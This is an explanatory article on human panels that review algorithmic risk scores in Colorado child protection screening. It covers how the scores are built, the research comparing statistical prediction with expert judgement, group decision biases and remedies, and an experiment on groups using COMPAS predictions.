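# Human review panels that examine a model's inputs instead of accepting its score

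## What panels review and how a risk score is built

Many public agencies use statistical models to help them decide whom to investigate, treat or release. These models combine recorded facts about a person or case, called inputs or features, into a score, which is a single number or category. Some agencies give the score to a panel, whose members review the underlying facts, discuss the case and reach a joint decision. Others ask a panel to examine the model itself and recommend which facts it should use. Whether such panels make decisions fairer, more accurate or easier to hold to account depends a good deal on what they see and when.

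### A screening meeting in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reproduces a Colorado child protection team's notes on one family. A tool had scored the children 8, 2 and 1 on a scale where 20 is the highest predicted risk that the agency will take a child into foster care. The team wrote that the family had used a crisis centre, that there were no marks or bruises, and that the allegation did not meet the criteria for abuse or neglect. It screened the report out, meaning it closed the report without an investigation, and suggested voluntary case management and prevention services. The absence of bruises could not have affected the scores, because the county's model does not use the allegation in the new report.

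Colorado calls these groups RED teams, for Review, Evaluate, Direct, and began requiring them in all 64 counties in 2015. According to *A Guide to RED Team in Colorado*, each team has three to five members, including at least one supervisor. One member runs the discussion, one reads the report aloud and one records the discussion in the state's database. The team must decide what abuse or neglect the report alleges, whether it meets the criteria for a response, and how quickly a caseworker should respond. Under the guide, teams should also weigh a family's strengths alongside the concerns, and distinguish maltreatment from "complicating factors" that make family life hard without amounting to abuse.

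Douglas County, a suburb of Denver, ran two or three of these teams each morning when it introduced a risk score in 2019. The county drew different members every day from a pool of about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, according to *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019). A supervisor approved each decision, and a second supervisor also had to review it if the team wanted to screen out a child under six.

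Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of the meetings and describe the order of work in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The team first reviewed the children's earlier contact with child protection and the parents' contact with the criminal courts. It then turned to the new report, perhaps from a teacher or a police officer, before discussing the case and deciding whether to investigate.

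### When the team sees the score

In Douglas County, a team with access to the tool formed an initial view before looking at the risk score, then made a final decision.

The county chose this order after trying both. About three months before launch, the developers ran mock meetings in which staff worked through recent reports, made a decision, saw the score and discussed whether to change their minds. They then learned what the real team had done and how the case had developed. In a four-week trial that followed, teams began by looking at the score before any discussion and later switched to looking at it after a preliminary decision. Seeing the score early could save time and reduce confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for a view one already holds. Seeing it late might push people to think harder about a decision they had just made. Some also worried that a team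 that saw a high score first would screen the child in without further thought. This would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, which they do not name but describe as one of Colorado's largest, did the reverse. Teams of about five listened to the full account of the call. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up each child's score and read it to the group, and the note-taker wrote it down. The team then deliberated until it reached a unanimous decision. Managers encouraged staff to consult the tool but did not require it.

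So a Douglas County team had already made a decision when it saw the score, which could do little more than prompt a second look. In the other county, people heard the score while they were still deciding. It could lead them to return to a part of the family's history they might have skimmed, or it could anchor the whole discussion. Because of this difference, results from one county do not automatically apply to the other.

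Neither county gave investigators access to the tool. Douglas County debated this at some length. Without the score, an investigator who reads only a mild allegation may not understand why the team wanted a visit, and may miss the chance to offer help. The county still withheld access because the score might interfere with the investigator's clinical judgement.

### From inputs to score

Both counties' tools rest on logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. The event in this case is a child's removal from home within two years. A toy version with two inputs and invented weights shows the mechanics:

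log-odds = −3 + 0.4 × earlier reports + 0.8 × earlier foster placement

The first input is a count. The second is 1 if the child has been in foster care before and 0 if not.

For a child with two earlier reports and no placement, the sum is −3 + 0.8 + 0, or −2.2. This is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of removal divided by the chance of no removal. The odds are therefore e to the power −2.2, or about 0.11. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of removal, 0.11 / 1.11, or about 10 percent.

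A second child has no earlier reports on file but one earlier placement. The sum is −3 + 0 + 0.8 = −2.2, the same as before, so the result is again 10 percent.

A panel that sees only "10 percent" cannot tell these two children apart. If it also sees the inputs, it can ask who made the two reports about the first child and whether anything came of them. Two calls from a parent in a custody fight may mean something different from two calls from a hospital. For the second child, the panel can ask how long ago the placement was and whether the adult whose behaviour led to it still lives in the home.

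Removing only the placement input from the formula lowers the second child's log-odds to −3, the odds to about 0.05, and the probability to about 5 percent, the same as for a child with no history.

| Child | Earlier reports | Earlier placement | Probability with both inputs | Probability without the placement input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | about 10% | about 10% |
| Second | 0 | 1 | about 10% | about 5% |
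| No history | 0 | 0 | about 5% | about 5% |

In practice, developers would re-estimate the remaining weights after dropping an input. Children who have been in care usually have earlier reports too, so the weight on reports would probably rise to partly compensate. This increase would not affect the second child's score, because that child has no earlier reports.

The Douglas County model does the same kind of sum with many more inputs. Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 501 possible inputs and dropped the 41 that related to race. Of the remaining 460, 218 recorded the family's use of public benefits. Another 155 covered its history with child protection and juvenile justice, such as the number of referrals in the past 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, or whether a parent had been in care as a child. A further 51 covered the age and gender of the people involved, and 10 covered open cases.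 The last 26 described how many people the new report named and in what roles, but not what the caller alleged.

The developers set the weights with LASSO, a variant of logistic regression that caps the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. They also tried XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost predicted removals somewhat better, but they kept LASSO because it was easier to run and interpret.

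The screen shows a score from 1 to 20 rather than the predicted probability. To set the scale, the developers ranked the children in their Denver-area data by predicted probability and divided them into twenty equal groups, so the top 5 percent get a 20 and the bottom 5 percent get a 1. A report's score is the highest score of any child in it. Because the scale is based on rank, equal steps in score can mean very different changes in probability. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a 15 meant 14 percent, and a 20 meant 48 percent. Either child in the toy example, with a 10 percent chance of removal, would score somewhat below 15 there, which looks more alarming than a 90 percent chance of staying at home.

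### Case review and model review

In case review, a panel examines one person's file, with or without a score, to decide that case. The panel might ask who made the two calls or how long ago the placement was. In model review, a panel examines which inputs a model uses and how it uses them, either before the agency adopts the model or while it is in use. That panel might ask whether an earlier placement should count at all.

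Case reviewers can draw on complementary information, meaning relevant facts that they have and the model lacks. In Douglas County, this included the text of the new report and the parents' court records, which staff could read but the model did not use. Such facts can justify an override, a decision that departs from what the score suggests, and sometimes the law requires one. Grimon and Mills give the example of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate however low the score. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the team should not send an investigator if the new allegation doesn't meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. An override changes the decision in one case but not the formula, so the next family with the same inputs gets the same score.

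Model reviewers, by contrast, can change the scores of many children at once but cannot check the facts of an individual case, such as whether anyone saw a bruise. If they remove the placement input, the risk score changes for every child who has been in care, including children whom no panel would have thought to discuss.

They also need different material: the list of inputs, the weights, and some idea of how each input affects the scores of different groups. Agencies do not always supply it. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the developers agreed on the inputs with local partners, and the full list is public. But an agreement between the developers and the county keeps secret which of those inputs LASSO retained, so an outsider could object to an input without learning whether it affects the score.

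Crossing out the objectionable inputs is not enough, because other inputs can be proxies that stand in for another trait, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Douglas County's model has no race inputs, but nearly half of its candidate inputs concern public benefits. These closely track poverty, so where poverty and ethnicity are correlated, they can also carry some information about ethnicity. Deciding whether to drop them for that reason is harder, since benefit records may also help predict which children the agency will later remove from their homes.

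### What would count as a better decision

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out to be right, meaning that the team investigates where a child is in danger and leaves the family alone where no child is. It is difficult to measure. Removal into foster care depends on the agency's own actions, so a model that predicts removal is partly predicting the agency's habits. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that removal only stands in for a wider set of harms, and they also compared the scores with later records of severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. Grimon and Mills used hospital admissions. Whichever records are used, an investigation can change what happens next, so a child who comes to no harm after a visit may have been safe all along or may be safe because of the visit.

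A panel can also be accurate overall but still treat groups differently. One test for this is accuracy equality, which holds when decisions are correct equally often for each group. Another compares the groups' false positive rates. In child protection, a false positive is an investigation of a family where no child was in danger, and the rate is the share of all such families that the team investigates.

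The two tests can give different results. Suppose there are two groups of 100 children, each with 20 children in danger and 80 who are safe. In the first group, the team misses 12 of the children in danger and needlessly investigates 8 of the safe ones. In the second, it misses 4 and needlessly investigates 16. The team makes 20 mistakes in each group, so accuracy equality holds at 80 percent. But the false positive rate is 10 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second. Safe children in the second group are twice as likely to be investigated, and children in danger in the first group are three times as likely to be missed.

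The developers in Douglas County checked for calibration, which means that children with the same score are equally likely to be removed from home whatever their race. A calibrated score does not guarantee that a panel using it will make equally good decisions for each group. Calibration is also measured against past removals, whether or not they were justified. If an agency has been too quick to remove children of one race, a model can reproduce that pattern and still be well calibrated.

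Accountability is harder to measure. It requires the panel to give reasons, someone to answer for the decision, and the people affected to have a way to challenge it. Colorado's rule on RED teams covers the first two. Both the text in force in early 2023 and the amendment proposed in *Review, Evaluate, Direct (RED) Teams* (Connell, 2023) require the team to document its discussion and the justification for its decision, and a certified supervisor to approve that decision by the end of the day. The amendment was meant to give counties more say over when to convene a team, because the meetings were taking more than 6,000 staff hours a month statewide. Neither version of the section on RED teams mentions risk scores, so a team can comply fully without recording why it followed or departed from a score.

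The route for challenging a decision is narrower. Under the state's *Child Welfare Grievance Resolution Process*, a parent can complain to the county and, if the county does not resolve the complaint, ask it to refer the matter to the Child Protection Ombudsman. But the rule covers only complaints about how an employee behaved, so anyone contesting the decision itself must use whatever appeal Colorado law provides. Grimon and Mills also point out that families often never hear about reports the team screens out. So when a team wrongly leaves a child without a visit, there may be nobody outside the agency who knows enough to object.

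## Why group review might improve on a score, and procedures meant to secure the gain

When a panel overrides a score, it assumes that its own judgment of the case is better than the score. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1920s, mostly with single experts but sometimes with staff meetings, and formulas have nearly always done at least as well as people.

### The record of statistical prediction

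Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the question to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess looked at 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders, such as age, the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

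A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia comes closer to a panel. At a diagnostic conference, psychiatric staff forecast each patient's outcome. The researcher, Wittman, made a rival forecast with a scale that combined 30 ratings from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination, using weights Wittman chose by judgement from earlier research. The scale was right for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and the staff for 52 percent. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent. Over all 343 patients, that comes to about 81 percent for the scale and 45 percent for the staff. The scale combined its ratings in the same way every time, but many of them were impressions, some highly interpretive, so its lead did not come from hard data.

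Extra information has not reliably made experts more accurate than a formula. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal form. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well and men's grades better.

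The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of statistical prediction and expert judgment in a 1954 book and concluded that the statistical method was equal or superior in practically all of them. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and 64 were ties, even though in most of the studies the expert had seen all the information used in the formula and more. Experience and professional training made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of that work, put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 percent. When the two methods tie, the formula still has the advantage of being cheaper. Meehl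 once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply an equation.

Some of the gap may reflect different thresholds for action rather than different skill. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and diagnostic rules largely to how much suspicion each requires before calling a case positive. Which is preferable depends on how the harm of a missed illness compares with that of a false alarm. Similarly, a child protection team that investigates more families than a score would suggest may be judging the risk well but be less willing to miss a child in danger.

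Still, there is reason to expect unaided judgement to do worse than the formula, because people weigh the same facts differently on different occasions. The toy formula gave a child with two earlier reports a 10 percent chance of removal. A worker who has just come off a bad case and doubles the weight on reports would put the chance at 20 percent. Organisations can measure this kind of inconsistency with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases separately. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) reports that such audits often find differences of 50 percent or more between people whom their employer treats as interchangeable. Each override can reintroduce inconsistency that the formula had removed.

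### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. If a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, nobody would stick with that figure after learning that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The people who built the formula had no reason to include broken legs, because they are rare. But there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may turn up in a good number of cases. The oldest form of the argument from complementary information is that a person can notice such facts even when they are not among the formula's fixed inputs.

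Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it proves much about ordinary overrides. In a yes-or-no prediction, whenever the expert and the formula disagree, exactly one of them is right. If experts were right in most of those disagreements, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. The comparative studies found that they were not, so their overrides, taken together, cannot have been right more often than wrong.

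The cast is also an unusually good reason to override a score, because anyone can see it and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans for the evening. A caseworker who overrides a score because a father seemed evasive has a weaker reason, since another worker might not have found him evasive and evasive fathers are not reliably dangerous.

Some overrides rest on a real broken leg, a decisive fact the formula omits, but others come from weighing the formula's own facts differently on the day. The second kind can do more harm than the first does good. In an invented example, a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100 and an expert disagrees with it in 20. In 5 of those 20, the expert has found a broken leg and is right 4 times. In the other 15, the expert has only reweighed the same facts and is right 5 times. The expert gains 9 cases, loses 11 and ends up right in 68. An expert who disagreed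 only over broken legs would gain 4, lose 1 and be right in 73. If a manager stopped the broken-leg overrides but allowed the others, the total would fall to 65, a risk that Grove and Meehl raise themselves.

They advised that, if research bore this out, experts should be allowed to override the score, but only when they met a high threshold. They knew of no study that had tested it. For a panel, a high threshold might require members to name the fact behind the override, confirm that the model lacks it and explain why it all but settles the matter. The Colorado case of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would easily meet that threshold.

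Grove and Meehl also suggest looking at past cases in which experts beat the formula and adding the facts they used. They propose recording team meetings to collect the facts that staff bring up when they argue for a decision. If the same broken-leg fact kept turning up in case review, the model reviewers would then receive it as a candidate input.

### What five opinions are worth

Nearly all this research compares people with a formula, whereas a review panel also sees the formula's score. The main theoretical reason to hope that such a panel could do better comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members' errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. The probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

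Take five members who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are right. The total is 0.837, so if five people are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With eleven people, it would be right about 92 percent of the time.

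If the members also see a score that is right 70 percent of the time, and all of them copy it in half of all cases, the panel is no better than the score in those cases. Its overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 77 percent, which halves the panel's gain over the score. If the members copy separately, each in a random half of the cases, accuracy drops to about 75 percent, because a block of votes then follows the score in nearly every case. A manager watching such a panel would see members disagree in most meetings and might never suspect a problem.

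The theorem also implies that voting can make a panel less accurate than its individual members. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time on some type of case, perhaps because they all share a mistaken belief about some kind of family, a majority of five is right about 32 percent of the time. And if the score were right 90 percent of the time, these five people would do better to copy it than to vote. Independence is worth protecting when the members and the score are roughly equally accurate, and Meehl's evidence suggests that agencies should check whether they are before assuming it.

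Panel members are never fully independent, since they hear the same report and often share the same training, and discussion makes them less so. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt argued in 2013 that a joint estimate from two people deserves twice the weight of one person's, because two independent inputs went into it. In a published reply, Minson and Mueller objected that by the time a pair has agreed on an estimate, each person's contribution already reflects the other's. Adding members may not help either. PsyPost's *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision-making* (2014) reports that Princeton researchers found that when a decision depends on several factors, large groups can fix on a few pieces of information and do worse than small ones, which gives some support for the Colorado teams' size of three to five.

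### Counting the same history twice

A panel can also go wrong with true facts. Suppose 1 in 10 children reported to an agency will later enter foster care, which gives odds of 1:9. One child has a history of earlier reports that is four times as common among children who enter care as among those who do not. This history multiplies the odds by 4, to 4:9, so the child's risk is 4/13, or about 31 percent. A model that includes the history would produce this figure.

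The panel sees the score, then reads about the earlier reports in the file. The reports are alarming, and the members feel the risk must be higher than the score. If they give the history its full weight again, they multiply the odds by 4 a second time. The odds become 16:9 and the risk 64 percent. The estimated risk has doubled, although nobody has made a factual mistake or learned anything new.

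| What the panel counts | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all reported children | 1:9 | 10% |
| Average and history, as in the score | 4:9 | 31% |
| Score, then the history again | 16:9 | 64% |
| Score, then a new fact that halves the odds | 2:9 | 18% |

In the last row, the panel serves its purpose by using information that no input records. It might have learned that the adult behind the earlier reports has moved abroad, which lowers the risk to 18 percent. If the panel had the same information but counted the history twice, it would arrive at 47 percent.

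Panel members can't avoid double counting unless they know which of the facts they discuss are already in the score, and even then it is hard to read a vivid account of past neglect and give it no further weight. In Douglas County, the score covers much of the child protection history that teams review but none of the parents' court records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania also gives its child protection screeners a risk score. According to Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, decision-makers there can look up the data behind the score in the same computer system that holds other documents, plans and assessments. Veale wants the county to keep investing in that system so that staff don't have to rely on the score alone. That is sensible, but staff who look up the data can easily give it extra weight when the score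 already reflects it.

Panels should still consider the inputs, because members may learn something about them that the model lacked. They may find that the earlier reports concern another family with the same name, which brings the risk back down from 31 percent to 10, or that both calls came from a parent in a custody dispute. Members go wrong when they treat an input as a further reason for worry without any such new information.

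New facts can also overlap with old ones. A teacher may have reported a bruise only because she knew about the earlier investigations and was watching the child closely. Her call is partly a result of that history, so a panel that treats it as wholly independent will overstate the risk, though by a smaller amount.

### How discussion goes wrong

When panel members know facts that the model lacks, those facts help only if somebody mentions them, and people in groups are surprisingly bad at this. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral. When every member read all the facts, 83 percent of the groups chose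 A.

In other groups, the researchers gave each member all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each person. In some of these groups, the facts also made B look good, and in others the members were split between B and C. Together, the four members still had every fact, and the instructions warned them that colleagues might know things they did not. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile because members can identify the best option only by combining their facts.

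One cause is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30 percent of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Members also tend to bring up facts that support what they already think. After the discussion, students in the uneven groups remembered more good points about the winner than before, though most of them had already read those points. A split between B and C made no difference, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to force a wider search. All seven of the uneven groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

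The pattern extends beyond experiments in which students choose hypothetical presidents. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and found a strong tendency to spend time on facts that everyone already had. Teams that shared more of their unique facts performed better, with a correlation of 0.50. General openness, such as keeping colleagues up to date, had a weaker correlation of 0.32. Teams whose members knew different things had the most to gain from sharing, but they shared less than teams whose members knew much the same things. An earlier experiment, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), found that the quality of a group's decision depended on how much unshared information it discussed, but not on how much shared information it discussed.

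In a Colorado screening meeting, everyone knows what the report says, and everyone knows the score once somebody has read it out. The group can overlook a fact that only one member knows, such as that the grandmother moved in last month, and that kind of fact is the most likely to be missing from the model.

Discussion can also polarize a group, pushing members further in the direction they already leaned. One explanation is that each person holds a few arguments the others haven't heard, and most of these favour the side the group already prefers. Stasser and Titus found a similar shift, although they recorded only which candidate people preferred, not how strongly. Where everyone had all the facts, support for A rose from 67 to 85 percent after discussion. In the groups given an overly favourable picture of B, support for B, the wrong choice, rose from 61 to 75 percent. Discussion increased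 agreement in both sets of groups, so a supervisor who took agreement as a sign of quality would have been badly misled by the second.

Rank adds a further pressure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, set up 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus the seniors would decide. The experiment mainly tested an AI devil's advocate, but in the ordinary discussions without it, seniors averaged 5.94 and juniors 3.67 on a seven-point scale of how safe they felt to speak. There were only 12 juniors, all outnumbered as well as outranked, and those who felt unsafe may still have spoken up about something important. But a screening team always includes a supervisor, who may also read out the score. In that case, a new caseworker who thinks the score is wrong has to contradict the supervisor as well as the score.

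### Private ratings before discussion

The simplest remedy for deference is to have members record their judgments before they know what anyone else thinks. Each member reads the file alone and writes down a rating and the facts behind it. The panel starts its discussion only after a chair has collected the sheets. Afterward the members rate the case again in private, and the panel takes the average or the majority as its decision or as the starting point for one.

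The first set of ratings preserves the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. Averaging them also reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the average of five independent ratings has about 45 percent of the random error of one. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five raters share.

Private ratings do not solve a hidden profile, though. Stasser and Titus had every student record a private preference before the discussion, and the groups still failed. Counting those preferences instead of holding a discussion wouldn't have helped, since fewer than a quarter of the students in the uneven groups favoured A. Members have to share the missing facts before a second rating can improve on the first.

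In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave some participants false information about which option their colleagues preferred and told others nothing. Those who believed they knew their colleagues' preferences were less likely to find the best option, because they paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. Mojzisch told the BPS Research Digest that 90 percent of group discussions begin with members exchanging their preferences. If that is roughly right, most groups start by doing something that makes a good decision less likely. Before sharing the ratings, the chair should therefore ask each person for a fact that nobody has mentioned yet.

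These experiments involved colleagues' opinions rather than scores, but a score read out at the start might plausibly have the same effect on attention. That would favour the Douglas County order, in which reviewers see the score after making a first decision.

There is decent evidence for structuring how members share facts. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch counted a discussion as structured if, for example, members were told to go through all the information before deciding or followed a format that made everyone take part. Structured discussions tended to involve more sharing, with a correlation of 0.41 across 13 comparisons. It also helps if members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other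 did best when each member held clues the others lacked. A standing panel, or a rota of colleagues like the one in Douglas County, may therefore suit this work better than new outsiders each time.

Another option is to appoint someone to argue against whatever the group seems to favour. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the best option is very well hidden, and the conflict might harm a team that meets every morning.

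### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, eliminates the meeting. A coordinator sends the experts the same questions, and each replies separately with an estimate and reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts can revise their answers in a second round. After two or three rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the coordinator takes the median as the group's view.

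Because the replies are anonymous, nobody knows which argument came from the director, so the method limits the influence of rank more than a private rating followed by a meeting does. Quiet experts also have as much room as talkative ones to make their case in writing. However, the method is slow, and a Colorado team has to decide the same day. It looks better suited to model review, where a panel could spend a few weeks on whether an earlier foster placement should count and how much.

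Grove and Meehl recommend Delphi for a very similar purpose. They suggest that an agency without a suitable formula could build one by using Delphi to pool its own experts' opinions. They expect the formula to do at least as well as the experts' everyday judgement, and probably somewhat better, because it applies the pooled view the same way in every case. They base this prediction on the general record of formulas and offer no trial of Delphi to support it.

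The findings of Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt suggest that the rounds could backfire if each summary opens with the median. The experts would see what their colleagues prefer and might drift towards it without reading the reasons. Their answers would then converge and look like a consensus, even if nobody had learned anything. A cautious coordinator might circulate only the facts and arguments after the first round, and leave the numbers for later.

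### Rating one attribute at a time

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed their mediating assessments protocol for company boards and investment committees. It is aimed at confirmation bias, which affects one person as much as a group. An interviewer who decides early on that a candidate is an extrovert asks questions that confirm it. The protocol delays the overall impression by breaking the decision into parts. For a board considering whether to buy another company, it works like this:

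1. The board or its staff list a handful of attributes that matter to the decision, such as cost savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the management.
2. The staff gather evidence on each attribute and rate it from that evidence alone, leaving aside how important the attribute is and how the others are turning out.
3. The board takes the attributes one by one. Members consider each rating first individually and then as a group, and accept it or change it.
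4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until the board has finished every attribute. The exception is a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud, which ends the discussion at once, much as a broken leg would.
5. The chair displays all the ratings together, and only then do members discuss the overall decision and vote.

For recurring decisions, the protocol's designers recommend rating each case by comparing it with known earlier ones. An investment firm they call VC Co. keeps a list of the founders it has met, and members ask whether a new founder's technical skills are comparable to those of particular founders near the top. A place on a list of familiar names is harder to misread than a word like "strong", which can mean different things to different members.

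A child protection team could borrow most of this. It might rate the seriousness of the new allegation, how much the caller could have seen, and whether a protective adult lives in the home, comparing each with past cases that everyone remembers. The team could also leave the family's record with the agency off the rating sheet to avoid counting it twice, since the score already covers it. Members could still correct errors in the record.

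The supporting evidence comes mostly from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores on six traits, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The plain average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony add that dozens of later hiring studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

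Research on marking suggests the same. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, found that people who graded single essays were swayed by their first impressions. When they graded a portfolio of several essays, they withheld an overall verdict and averaged the parts fairly accurately, although these portfolios were more uniform than real ones usually are. In medical education, *Asking for Less and Getting More* (2018) concludes that assessors may do better when they concentrate on fewer aspects of a trainee's competence, either by judging them in sequence or by dividing them among several people.

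There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. Members of VC Co. said it saved time and pointed to several investments where they thought it had led to a better decision, but its designers acknowledge that any measurable effect will take years to assess.

They also disagree with Meehl about the last step. They advise against fixed weights for the attributes, partly because executives dislike them, and leave the final decision to informed intuition. Grove and Meehl would combine the ratings with a formula, as Wittman did in 1941. The army results partly support both sides, since the average did better than the old kind of intuition but worked best alongside a late intuitive rating. A panel could likewise calculate the average first and ask members to write down their reasons before departing from it.

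## Laboratory experiments on groups and on showing reviewers the inputs

In most experiments on groups and risk scores, participants read about a defendant, see an algorithm's prediction and decide whether the person will commit another crime within two years. Researchers can then compare the answers with what the defendant did, which is much harder with a child protection report.

### Groups and individuals with the same score

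Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They recruited 326 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw profiles of defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile listed eight inputs, including age, race, earlier crimes and the current charge, and appeared next to a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

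Everyone practised on eight defendants and learned the true outcome each time. Then 93 people judged six new defendants alone, while 92 groups judged six in a chatroom, where they had to agree on one answer. The groups were meant to have three members, but dropouts left 43 with only two. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
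| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct for Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Correct for white defendants | 62.4% | 58.7% |

The small difference in overall accuracy could easily be chance. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, but this helped them about as much as it hurt them. COMPAS was right for 57 percent of the profiles in the study. At the rates in the table, out of 100 such defendants, groups would correctly judge about 43 of the 57 for whom COMPAS was right and 14 of the other 43. That totals 57, about as many as they would get right by copying COMPAS every time. Individuals would correctly judge about 36 and 20, for a total of 56.

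Copying COMPAS's prediction was reasonable, because in a pilot, people who judged the same defendants without it were right only 47.5 percent of the time. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of three such people with independent errors would be right about 46 percent of the time, slightly less often than one person alone.

The chat logs contain some clues about why groups deferred more. Many conversations started with the prediction, and some members brought it up again later to support their own view. Others used it as a tiebreaker. After an inconclusive discussion of a car theft, for example, one member wrote that "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

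The experiment's rules encouraged this. Pairs have no majority, and nobody could move on until everyone had chosen the same answer. Using a score to settle a tie is reasonable if the score is more accurate than a coin toss. But these participants had seen the prediction before they formed an opinion, so it could influence the decision twice, first through each member's view and again when they disagreed.

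Groups sometimes rejected the prediction. In one case COMPAS predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and a member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and the first was as a juvenile. The others quickly agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups defer when all their members are unsure, but reject the prediction when one member firmly disagrees. Groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale).

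### Fairness, diversity and responsibility

The groups' main advantage was a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate. The gap narrowed mostly because groups made better decisions about Black defendants, but partly because they made worse decisions about white ones.

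Groups were nearly as accurate for one race as for the other, but their mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, groups wrongly predicted reoffending 12 points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Among those who did reoffend, groups failed to predict it 6.5 points less often for Black defendants. These two gaps nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure. Individuals' mistakes differed in the same directions, by 18.8 and 7.5 points. The differences between groups and individuals on these two error rates were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that groups reduced either gap.

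Even the accuracy result is fairly fragile. Its p-value was 0.028, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 3 percent of the time if groups and individuals were equally fair. But it was one of three main fairness measures, and the other two showed no significant difference. A standard correction for testing three measures would raise the p-value to about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

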